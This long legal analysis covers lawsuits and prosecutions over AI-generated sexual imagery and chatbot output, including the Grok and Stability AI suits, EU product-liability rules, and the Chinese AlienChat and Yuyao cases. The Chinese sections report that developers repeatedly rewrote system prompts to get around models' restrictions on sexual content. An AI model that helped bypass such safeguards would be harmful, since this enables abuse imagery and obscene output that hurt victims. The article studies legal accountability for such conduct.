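The lawyers describe the fixed sum as payable for each victim in one place and for each violation in another. Jane Doe 4 could be owed $150,000 under the first reading and more than $1 billion under the second, if each of the 7,000 images counted separately. The first reading fits the statute better, since the statute refers to the damages "such person" sustains. Even under that reading, a class of 2,000 people would be owed at least $300 million.

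The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be that these crimes require knowledge. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld an award of $150,000 to each of two girls against a lawyer who had edited innocent photographs of them into sexual images for use as court exhibits. The case helps the plaintiffs because the lawyer was liable for altered images that he had not distributed online. But he had made the images himself and knew what they showed. The plaintiffs mostly allege that xAI knew what Grok could do and what some users were doing with it, but a court may require knowledge of particular pictures.

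Masha's Law fits Stability AI even less well if the app used a downloaded model, because the company's computers would not have made, stored or sent the plaintiffs' pictures. The plaintiffs also allege that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset containing CSAM. That might support a possession claim by the children in the dataset, but the plaintiffs do not appear to be among them. A survivor in another proposed class action, filed on 26 August, alleges more directly that xAI trained Grok on images of her own abuse, according to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*.

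The plaintiffs' trafficking claim is that the companies profited from a venture that exploited children. Under federal law, sex trafficking of a minor involves a "commercial sex act", meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value. The suspect in Tennessee allegedly traded his files for other CSAM, so he may have received something of value. But a generated picture doesn't record an act that happened, so a court may decide that the statute doesn't cover it.

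The trafficking claim may still be worth making because it could avoid Section 230 immunity. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified that immunity as a central issue when the teenagers sued. Courts have mostly held that Section 230's exception for federal crimes covers prosecutions, not civil suits such as those under Masha's Law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for some civil trafficking claims. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Does v. Reddit* (2022) that this exception applies only if the company itself knowingly took part in or benefited from trafficking, and that turning a blind eye is not enough.

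Section 230 may not protect Stability AI at all when someone downloads its model, because the immunity covers interactive computer services and someone else would be running the service.

### Design defect, negligence and public nuisance

The state-law claims concern what the companies built, so they depend less on whether anyone knew about a particular picture. The March complaint lists much the same standard safeguards as the adults' class action over Grok and alleges that xAI used none of them. That allegation is too broad, because the complaint also cites an instruction forbidding Grok to create CSAM, and such instructions are among the safeguards it lists.

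In another instruction, published in November 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to infer from words such as "teenage" or "girl" that a person was underage. This rule may make sense for ordinary text questions, where most users mean no harm, but it makes much less sense for requests to undress somebody in a photograph.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that if an image model can produce sexual pictures of adults, it can't be reliably prevented from producing them of children, so the only safe design blocks all sexual images. That is probably too absolute for a hosted service, which can also check every result, but such checks miss some images, and a miss is very harmful. Under California's main test for complex products, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. xAI would have to argue that the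 benefits of its "spicy" mode outweigh the harm to children, which is unlikely to appeal to a jury.

xAI might answer that Grok is a service, that the users committed the crimes, or that it had reasonable safeguards. It did not respond to questions from NPR, the public broadcaster whose report Michigan Public carried. Stability AI told the broadcaster that it had "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

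Public nuisance is a claim about harm to the community as a whole, and the plaintiffs want better safeguards for everyone as well as money for themselves. California courts will sometimes apply the claim to a product. In the lead-paint case *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the court held paint companies liable because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger. xAI advertised a mode for sexual content, which the plaintiffs can compare to that promotion. They would need similar evidence against Stability AI, and releasing a general-purpose model is weaker evidence than advertising a harmful use.

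State law could also affect who pays. The amended complaint includes groups of Tennessee residents, and Tennessee is among the states whose courts have refused to let a careless party reduce its share by blaming a criminal it had a duty to stop. If that law applies, a company found negligent might have to pay without any deduction for the user's fault. The plaintiffs would first have to establish that the company owed them a duty to stop the user.

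### Whether Stability AI loosened its safeguards

The lawsuit alleges that Stability AI made a safer model and then abandoned the approach because users disliked it.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022 with a filter that checked finished images for nudity. Anyone who downloaded the model could turn the filter off. For version 2.0, in November, the company removed sexual images from the training data. This is a stronger safeguard because a model trained on few such images is bad at making them until someone trains it further.

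The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, linked the decision to child protection. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW, or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content. The plaintiffs now make a similar argument against both companies, and Mostaque's statement is probably their best evidence that Stability AI foresaw the problem.

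The tightening is therefore well documented, but the loosening is only partly documented. In December 2022, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter. It said that it had listened to users, that the first filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people, and that the new one still removed adult content. The next major version, SDXL, came out in July 2023, and its technical report gave no details about sexual images in the training data.

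CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports the plaintiffs' claim that Stability AI gave in to "disgruntled" users. The explanation for version 2.1 suggests a more innocent motive, since a model that draws people badly is also less useful for lawful pictures. The training records for SDXL would show whether the company put sexual images back into the training data, and its internal messages might show why.

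The plaintiffs also allege that Stability AI knew it had trained version 1.0 on CSAM. Researchers did not publicly identify CSAM in the dataset, LAION-5B, until December 2023, after the release of SDXL. The plaintiffs would need other evidence that the company knew in 2022.

### The Wisconsin–MIT study

The main published evidence about the different versions of Stable Diffusion comes from researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and other institutions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers video generators, but it also compares three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a website where people share modified models and the images they make with them. For each generation, the paper counts the models tagged as NSFW and the results for three sexual search terms.

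| Version | Modified models tagged NSFW | Ratio of NSFW to other models | Results for sexual search terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | At least 179,345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

The researchers say the fall and rise suggest a strong association between filtered training data and less sexual use. They acknowledge that changes in the models' architecture or in users' tastes may have contributed.

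Their ratios suggest that version 2.x's general unpopularity explains much of the difference. Dividing the number of NSFW models by the ratios gives about 76,000 other models for version 1.x and only about 930 for version 2.x. The number of non-sexual models therefore fell about 80-fold, while the number of sexual ones fell about 200-fold. The filter may have caused some of the wider decline, either because it made pictures of people worse or because many users wanted a single model for every purpose.

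The counts also include lawful pictures of adults who do not exist, so they don't measure abuse. The researchers assume that sexual use in general is a reasonable guide to abusive use.

For video, they chose ten popular open-weight model families and counted mentions on six Reddit forums, on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models. Stability AI's video model accounted for 46% of the search results in the sexual Reddit forums and 24% in the others. On Civitai and the archive, its share was slightly lower for sexual models than for the rest, so there is mixed evidence that it is especially popular for sexual material. Alibaba's Wan models had a larger share of the sexual results than of the others on every site. Alibaba had reported filtering its training data, so a filter may not be enough.

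The same team looked at Grok's video tool on Reddit in November 2025 and found it less associated with sexual content than the leading open models. Weeks later, users used Grok to make millions of sexualised images. A company that hosts its model can prevent misuse more easily than one that releases its model for others to run, but only if it uses the control that hosting provides.

### The case for holding a releaser liable

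A plaintiff in a design case usually has to argue that the maker could have built something safer. Stability AI had already released version 2.0, so it would struggle to argue that filtering the training data was impossible or unaffordable. Given Mostaque's statement, it would also struggle to argue that nobody had thought of the danger.

Others had warned about the danger too. In 2022 Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that people could use Stable Diffusion almost effortlessly to make sexual images of specific people. Their post came after version 1.0, so it is better evidence about what Stability AI should have foreseen when it released later models. (Casper and Yew are also among the authors of the study of the Civitai data, so these are not fully independent sources.)

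Safeguards in the original model can matter even though users may alter it. *Open Models, Open Risks* (2026) tested modified image models and found that many kept a meaningful degree of safety without any added protection. Others were high-risk, including some that looked harmless before testing. This weakens the argument that precautions taken before release are pointless because somebody will remove them.

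Kamachee and colleagues similarly argue that making misuse harder is worthwhile because it prevents some harm, even if the most skilled offenders get through. A determined user can retrain a filtered model, but many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. The researchers compare this with online piracy, where removing links from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14% even though pirated copies remained available.

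Arkansas has already adopted a version of this approach. An April 2025 law lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The claim belongs to the state, so the law would not directly compensate the person in the picture.

### The case against

A developer that releases an open model can't see how it is later used, so it can't tell a medical illustrator from an abuser. Liability would therefore mostly influence decisions made before release, and a company that couldn't predict how much it might owe might stop releasing models. Small developers and universities would be affected most. Kamachee and colleagues want stronger safeguards but still think open models are valuable for safety research and for limiting the concentration of power. They warn that gradual release, one of the precautions they recommend,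 can be too burdensome for small developers.

An equally serious objection is that others modify the models after release. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, Stable Diffusion models can make sexual images from simple requests but are worse at depicting a named person without further training, which other people supply, often as small add-on files. A court might decide that whoever made the add-on or built the app is the real cause of the harm, much as German criminal law places responsibility mainly on whoever last modified a model.

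That objection is weaker for video. According to the same study, a user can give a video model a single photograph of a person and have it animate her, so nobody may need to train the model to recognise her.

Even if a releaser can be liable, the plaintiffs have to connect their pictures to a particular version of Stable Diffusion. If the app used version 1, Stability AI's later decision about SDXL did not cause the harm. Another company, Runway, published the widely used version 1.5, and Stability AI at first asked for its removal. If the app used SDXL, Stability AI could argue that the suspect would otherwise have picked an app with a different model. A related difficulty arose in copyright litigation over Stable Diffusion, where a judge in the same federal district wrote in 2024 that the type of claim depended partly on how people other than Stability AI use the model, according to IPWatchdog's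 *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024).

The argument from version 2.0 is persuasive that the harm was foreseeable and that a safer design was available. The plaintiffs still have to establish most of what they need to prove causation.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The nearest American precedent for suing a model's supplier is Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies. She sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbot app, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the underlying technology.

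On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida let most of the case continue, including claims against Google. She accepted that an app can be a product when the complaint is about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Google could be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Conway decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for these claims to proceed. The Center for Humane Technology, which supported Garcia's case, called the decision a "tidal shift" in *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

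No court decided whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle the case and several similar ones in other states, but they did not disclose the terms. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's decision at an early stage, and courts in California need not follow it.

*Garcia* helps the Tennessee plaintiffs mainly with their original claim against xAI. xAI's position would resemble Google's if it had worked closely with the developer to fit Grok into the app, but only slightly if it merely sold standard API access to anyone who signed up. Stability AI's position is even less like Google's, because a developer can build an app on a downloaded model without any contact with the company. Against Stability AI, the plaintiffs would have to rely on the other branch of the component rule and prove that the model itself was defective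 when the company released it.

The cases also differ in who was hurt. Garcia's son used the app, while none of the five Jane Does is said to have asked for the pictures. That should not defeat the design claims in California, where courts have long allowed injured bystanders to sue a product's maker. The companies also can't argue that the plaintiffs chose the risk.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

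The EU has settled some of these questions by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL came out too early to be covered, but new models and apps may be.

Under the directive, software is a product whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness or be the customer. The content of a digital file is not a product, so the claim would be about the generator, not the picture.

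If a defective component makes an app defective, the person harmed can normally sue the makers of both. A component can be software or a connected digital service, so an API provider would find it hard to defend itself by arguing that it only supplied a service. The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app developer's instructions. The maker of a general image model might use this defence against a claim over an app built for undressing people.

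Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes responsible as a manufacturer. This would apply to a developer who retrains a general model on sexual images and sells the result. The original maker remains liable for any defect that was already there. A company that keeps control of a product through updates is also liable for a defect that appears after the first sale if its own update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

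Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. The exemption would usually cover a university that posts a model for other researchers, but not a business that builds the model into a paid app. That business would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the app. Stability AI would have trouble claiming the exemption for its recent models, because it charges larger businesses to use them and its licences restrict what users may do.

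A victim of deliberate abuse could collect full damages from the manufacturer and leave it to pursue the user, since a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes her. But the product must be defective. Courts judge that partly by its reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble includes misuse only where it is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A company could argue that a serious crime is unreasonable misuse, however predictable. The victim could respond that the product violates the AI Act's ban on nudification systems, since a product is presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. It is uncertain whether courts will treat the ban as such a rule.

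The argument from Stable Diffusion 2.0 would also be weaker in Europe. A product is not defective there merely because a better one is already on the market, so a claimant would have to show that the later model was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data not used for work. An invasion of privacy, discrimination or a purely financial loss does not by itself support a claim. Jane Doe 2 says she sought medical help because anxiety kept her from sleeping. In Europe, someone in her position might recover damages if a doctor diagnosed a recognised condition. A woman who was humiliated by the same kind of picture but did not become ill would have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR.

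## The AlienChat prosecution in China

While the Tennessee teenagers are suing the companies whose models allegedly ran inside an app, Chinese prosecutors charged the developers of an app called AlienChat. It was a companion chatbot that used foreign companies' language models to offer young people intimacy and emotional support. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months over sexual text that the app had generated in private chats. They appealed, and on 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld both sentences in a final judgment, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026).

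Chinese law bans obscene material to protect public morals, whether or not it depicts a real person and whether or not that person consented. Unlike the Grok cases, the prosecution therefore did not depend on harm to someone shown in the output. Most sexual fiction that a chatbot writes for an adult would be lawful in the United States or Britain, so the offence has no close equivalent there. But the Shanghai courts also had to decide who produces a text that a user requests and a machine writes, and that question is relevant in any country.

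### What the developers built

AlienChat's developers began work in May 2023 and released the app in app stores the next month. They connected it to an overseas model and wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions sent to the model with each user's messages. Users chatted with fictional characters, and the app ranked the popular ones and rewarded their authors. By April 2024, when users' complaints led to the arrests, the app had about 116,000 registered users, including about 24,000 members who had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

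Police randomly sampled 150 paying users and had their 12,495 chats assessed. The assessors judged 3,618 of the chats (29%) obscene, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). That share gives some support to the developers' claim that the app had another purpose, but 141 of the 150 users had at least one obscene chat, so obscene output was hardly a rare malfunction. The sample left out the roughly 92,000 registered users who had not paid, and they may have used the app differently.

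### Why writing instructions counted as production

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who produces, copies, publishes, sells or disseminates obscene material for profit. These are alternative ways of committing a single crime, and the court names in the conviction whichever ones it finds the defendant used. The prison term is up to three years in an ordinary case, three to ten years in a serious one, and ten years to life in a particularly serious one.

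The authorities repeatedly changed their view of which offence the main developer had committed. As 刘 reports, police detained him for production. Prosecutors approved his arrest for production and dissemination, and for a separate offence of misusing information networks. Police then dropped dissemination when they sent the file back, but prosecutors charged him with dissemination alone. The trial court convicted him of production. The confusion is understandable because neither "production" nor "dissemination" describes a chatbot's reply very well.

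The trial court based its finding of production on the system prompt. It found that the developers had repeatedly rewritten the prompt to get around the model's restrictions on sexual content, and concluded that the model would not have kept generating obscene text without those changes. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court also found the changes were meant to make sexual conversations run more smoothly and not to improve the app's performance.

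The instructions therefore served as evidence of both causation and intent. Prosecutors rarely have a written statement of what a defendant wanted a machine to do, but here they had instructions that expressly permitted sexual content. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court took this wording as proof of intent and said the developers played a "decisive role" in production.

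The developers' review system checked only the characters' background descriptions, not what users typed or what the model wrote back. On its own, this gap would look more like poor supervision than production, but it was more damaging because the developers had also told the model that sexual content was allowed.

### Whether Article 9 can support a conviction

The trial court also cited Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services. Seven government agencies issued the measures on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August (李, 2024, *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规*). Article 9 says providers "shall lawfully bear the responsibilities of network information content producers", in the English version quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*. A provider is anyone who uses the technology to offer a generative AI service to the public, so the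 developer of a wrapper app counts as one.

The "producers" in Article 9 and the crime of "production" are different words in Chinese. Article 9 uses *shengchanzhe*, a regulatory term for people who make or publish online content, while the Criminal Law uses *zhizuo*, which means making. The English translations hide this difference and make Article 9 seem to decide the case. Article 9 also gives providers a producer's responsibilities, which is not the same as saying they made the content.

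The measures also cannot create a crime. They are agency rules, and under China's Legislation Law only a national statute can create one. Their penalty clause refers criminal cases to existing law.

Article 9 can still support a conviction indirectly. It makes it harder for a provider to argue that it merely passed on somebody else's content, and it can help show what the developers knew. The court found that, as industry insiders, they knew of the measures but neither carried out the required security assessment nor filed with the regulator. This is decent evidence that they ignored their duties, but a developer can skip both steps without intending to produce pornography.

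The intent had to come from the developers' instructions, because Article 9 was not enough by itself. If it were, the operator of any paid chatbot in China could become a criminal whenever a user got obscene text past its filter. The Hangzhou court required proof of fault before making a chatbot company pay for a false answer, and it would be strange to require less before sending someone to prison. Civil courts can hold a platform liable without criminal intent, as the Guangzhou Internet Court did in 2024 over infringing pictures of Ultraman (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

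Zhou Xiaoyang, the main developer's lawyer, argued that AlienChat was already running when the measures came out and that refining such a system takes time. This supports the defense for the first two months, but the app then ran for about eight more months under the new rules, and the ban on obscene material was much older than those rules.

### The arguments on appeal

Zhou's best-known argument was that each chat was between one user and the AI, and nobody else saw it. He asked how such a chat could have harmed the person who had steered it that way, according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*. Xu Hao, a lawyer not involved in the case, replied in China Daily that such chats may look private but the models and platforms behind them are public. Zhu Wei, a law professor, similarly argued that private behaviour stops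 being a private matter once an uncontrolled, profit-driven platform amplifies it.

Their reply is convincing about the nature of the business, because a shop that sells each customer a different magazine in a sealed envelope is still selling magazines to the public. It is less convincing about harm, because a picture on a public forum can reach children and people who don't want to see it, whereas AlienChat's text went to the person chatting. Xu raised the danger to minors, but the published accounts of the trial court's judgment mention no finding that minors had obscene chats.

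The trial court accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination. It still found serious social harm, because the number of obscene chats, the number of members and the income were all far above the criminal thresholds. Arguing that the chats were private could not answer a charge of production, because that offence does not require an audience.

Privacy may have affected the sentence. A 2004 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution service sets the threshold for online obscenity at 10,000 yuan of unlawful income. Cases involving 25 times that amount are considered particularly serious and carry a minimum of ten years in prison. AlienChat's membership fees were 363 times the threshold. The four-year sentence is so far below the minimum that the court can't have simply applied these thresholds to the whole sum. It may have given some weight to the privacy of the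 chats, or accepted that many members were also paying for conversations that were not obscene.

The defence also relied on users' testimony that they had led the chatbot into sexual conversations. The fact that anyone could join does not rebut this argument, because it has no bearing on who wrote the text. Users wrote part of every chat, so they look more like co-authors than someone who requests a fake nude in five words does. But the developers were selling to thousands of strangers and could expect many of them to try to start sexual chats. Particular chats became sexual because of what users wrote, but the model went along partly because of the developers' instructions. Two people can cause the same result, so the users' role does not rule out the developers'.

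Zhou's technical argument was potentially stronger. He said that foreign models at the time were prone to sexual output anyway, that technical experts agreed with him on this, and that his client had edited the instructions only to make the chatbot livelier and more emotionally responsive. He asked for experiments to test whether the same instructions would necessarily produce pornography.

"Necessarily" is too strict a test for a model whose answers vary. A more useful test would be to send the model the same user messages with and without the developers' changes. If, hypothetically, 25 chats in 100 became obscene without the changes and 29 with them, the developers would have contributed little. If the number rose from 1 to 29, the trial court was right. This test may no longer be possible if the 2023 versions of the models have been withdrawn.

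If the developers knew that the model tended to produce obscene text, they had more reason to check its messages, because they were selling them to anyone who paid. But failing to check would show only carelessness, and the crime requires intent. The prosecution's better reply is that the developers would not have needed to change the model repeatedly to permit obscene text if it already wrote such text readily.

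Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the developers had supplied a tool and had at most helped users to generate pornography. He questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users. His objection depends on the users being the main offenders, but Article 363 requires a profit motive, and people who paid to chat for their own entertainment had none. An AI user who seeks a profit can be guilty. A court in Hubei sentenced a man to ten months in prison for generating pornographic novels with an AI tool and selling them.

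The developers sold a service to the public, as a publisher sells books, and the police do not normally arrest a publisher's readers under this article. Yan's doubt that the developers *produced* the text is more persuasive. People can profit from obscene material they did not write, which may be why prosecutors preferred to charge dissemination.

Zhou also thought the authorities should have started with a warning or an order to fix the app, because the field was new and his client ran a start-up that had not built the model. This is a reasonable criticism of the decision to prosecute, but not a defence to the charge.

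### What the appeal court changed

The appeal court first heard the case on 14 January 2026. It adjourned to consider whether an authoritative expert should explain the technology, and held a second hearing on 21 May. In December it changed the conviction from producing obscene material for profit to "producing and disseminating" it for profit. News reports on the day of the ruling did not include the court's reasons or any account of what experts had told it.

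The unchanged sentences are weak evidence of how seriously the court took the added act. Production and dissemination are parts of one crime, and a Chinese appeal court can't increase a sentence when only the defendants have appealed.

Adding dissemination could matter a lot to other companies. The trial court had accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, and the appeal court evidently disagreed with at least the conclusion the trial court drew from that. Perhaps it decided that delivering a new text to the one customer who asked for it counts as dissemination, which would make it very hard for any paid service to rely on the privacy of its chats. Or it may have relied on features that extended beyond a single chat, such as the character rankings and the rewards for authors. In that case, a companion app without those features would have a better defence.

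### The Yuyao case

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has published fuller reasoning in a similar case. On 16 June 2026 it convicted six people who had run a companion chatbot that also made pictures. The leader, surnamed Zheng, had been a core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company. The group used an overseas company's model for text and a model on rented servers for pictures. It bypassed the text model's restrictions on sexual content and launched the service on an overseas platform in January 2025, according to an account published by a county prosecutor's office (绥滨县人民检察院, *将AI虚拟恋人异化为批量制黄工具，6人被判刑*, 2026).

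That account refers to the group making and spreading obscene content, but the court convicted all six of production alone. None of them appealed.

| | AlienChat | Yuyao |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene output | Text | Text and pictures |
| Customers' payments | 3.63 million yuan | About 170,000 yuan |
| Random sample | 3,618 of 12,495 chats obscene | More than 9,000 of 12,500 still pictures obscene |
| Final conviction | Producing and disseminating | Producing |
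| Prison terms | 4 years; 18 months | 3 years 1 month to 3 years 10 months |

The Yuyao defendants, like AlienChat's, said they had meant to offer companionship and that the users were the real makers. The court answered that users could choose a character and type instructions only within a framework the defendants had built. It concluded that the defendants had substantial control over the output, so their conduct was a direct cause of it. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, defined production as expressing particular ideas or feelings in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it, according to *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), a report in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报).

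Her definition fits people who design a service around sexual content. The point about the framework, taken alone, would apply to every chatbot provider, because every chatbot's users act within a framework that somebody else built. Zheng's group differs from an ordinary provider whose filter fails because its members deliberately bypassed the model's restrictions and then added features for making sexual pictures. They also ran contests for users to write sexual characters.

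The prosecutor in Yuyao argued that AI is still only a tool. xAI has made much the same argument about Grok to place responsibility on the person who types the request. The prosecutor instead placed responsibility on the developers, treating them as the people who had put the tool to criminal use.

The evidence of intent was stronger than in Shanghai. Zheng had consulted a lawyer and knew the project was illegal, but he thought the risk was manageable because the service ran overseas. The group claimed it had kept the service abroad to avoid harming people in China, but its internal messages showed that the developers had fixed the payment system for users in mainland China who had trouble paying.

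The judge did think private, on-request generation should affect the punishment. She said courts should distinguish it from bulk generation and public distribution, and should give less weight to totals that are high only because AI produces pictures so easily. The sentences are consistent with that view, since the court treated the case as serious rather than particularly serious. Under the 2004 interpretation, 5,000 obscene pictures would normally make a case particularly serious, and the sample alone contained more than 9,000. Private generation may therefore shorten a developer's sentence, but it doesn't protect the developer from conviction.

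### Where this leaves wrapper app developers

In both cases the defendants controlled the service that connected paying customers to a model. They wrote the instructions, chose the features and decided what to check. No report mentions charges against the overseas companies whose models they used. Those companies may simply have been beyond the reach of Chinese prosecutors, so the lack of reported charges is weak evidence that Chinese law would excuse a domestic API provider that knew what an app was doing.

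Both convictions depended on evidence of intent, so neither case makes a developer criminally liable just because a filter failed. That evidence would be missing for a wrapper app with ordinary instructions and a working check on its output. Liability is uncertain in cases between these, such as when a developer never invites sexual content but notices that customers are paying for it and leaves the filter weak.

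Developers of companion apps now also face dedicated rules. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that five agencies issued measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps because of the new rules, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for leaving it unclear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This split could clarify what a model's supplier must do when users reach the model through another company's app.

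## Action against nudification websites and their suppliers

Shanghai police were able to arrest AlienChat's developers, but the people behind nudification websites are harder to reach because many are anonymous or run small wrapper sites through companies in other countries. A victim or prosecutor can win in court and still find nobody to collect from, so some have turned to the firms that keep these sites running, including web hosts, app stores and payment processors.

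### The San Francisco suit

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudification websites. His office called the suit the first of its kind in *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). The sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

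The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024) relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets certain public lawyers sue a business over unlawful practices. A business that breaks another law, such as one on CSAM or deepfake pornography, also breaks this one. The City Attorney doesn't have to identify a particular woman or prove what she lost. But the remedies are limited to court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the women in the pictures get no damages.

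The first complaint named five companies and one man, and left room for 50 unknown defendants. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that Chiu's office contacted search and payment companies to trace the operators. A later version added four more people and another Estonian company.

One defendant, Briver LLC, settled in May 2025. It agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney (2025). At the maximum rate, that is the penalty for only 40 violations. Some domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, also helped the city. By 2 June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California.

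*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) includes a further update from Chiu. By February 2026, the city had formally delivered its complaint to eight defendants, and Chiu was still trying to deliver it to Gaofan Xu. Richard Tang had also settled. Chiu expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three companies (Itai Tech, Defirex and CodeBionic Labs). Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

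A site that blocks Californians can keep serving everyone else, and Californians can often get around the block with software that hides their location. The count doesn't show whether the operators opened new sites. A default judgment may not bring in much money, since courts often refuse to enforce another country's penalties. It is more useful as a document the city can show to an American registrar or host.

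Tang had argued that Section 230 and the right to free speech protected his Deepnude service, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. His settlement left open whether the owner of an app built for undressing people can defend it as a neutral tool, a question a ruling might have answered.

### Meta's suit over CrushAI's advertising

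In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Ltd., the company behind the CrushAI apps. Meta filed the suit in Hong Kong, where the company is based, which avoided some of the difficulty Chiu had with foreign defendants.

Meta asked for much less than Chiu did. It sought to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The case is about Meta's advertising rules, so Meta doesn't need to prove who made any picture or that it was illegal. But even if Meta wins, the apps can stay online and advertise elsewhere. *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that Meta also promised to share information about such apps with other technology companies.

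Meta alleges that Joy Timeline ran more than 87,000 ads that broke Meta's rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta presents this as evidence of how hard the company worked to evade it, but the number also reflects badly on Meta, which sold the ads and failed to catch them in review. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* describes CrushAI and similar apps using hundreds of advertising accounts and many web addresses that led to the same service. An order against one named company may do little if its owners can buy ads under another name. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

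### Finding ClothOff

A New Jersey teenager's suit against ClothOff shows that a victim may learn little even when she knows which site made the picture. She alleges that a classmate used the service in 2023 to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude image.

She first sued the classmate, partly to find out what he had made and from which photographs. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator that people then invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, because some of her claims rested on federal child pornography laws. This made it harder for her to get answers.

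In October 2025 she sued the service itself. Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025) summarises her claim that ClothOff lacked the safeguards needed to prevent CSAM and nonconsensual images. The suit names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two siblings in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the service. The defendants have been hard to find, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*. Even if a court lets her serve them by email, an American order is difficult to enforce in Belarus.

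India Weekly reports that she also named the messaging service Telegram as a nominal defendant because it hosted bots that gave access to ClothOff. A nominal defendant is included mainly so that the court's order can bind it, and the plaintiff doesn't have to accuse it of the underlying wrong. This could be the most practical part of her suit, since Telegram can remove a bot even if nobody finds the siblings.

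The plaintiff wants the operators to delete every nonconsensual image and close the service. ClothOff says that it is "technically impossible" to make CSAM with its software and that it deletes users' data automatically. If it does delete the data, few images may be left to remove, and the records that could connect a picture to ClothOff may also be gone.

Her complaint also alleges that several other nudification services use ClothOff's API. If so, shutting ClothOff down would at least interrupt those services. The allegation is untested, and no court appears to have ruled on her claims yet.

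### Knowing the boys but not the app

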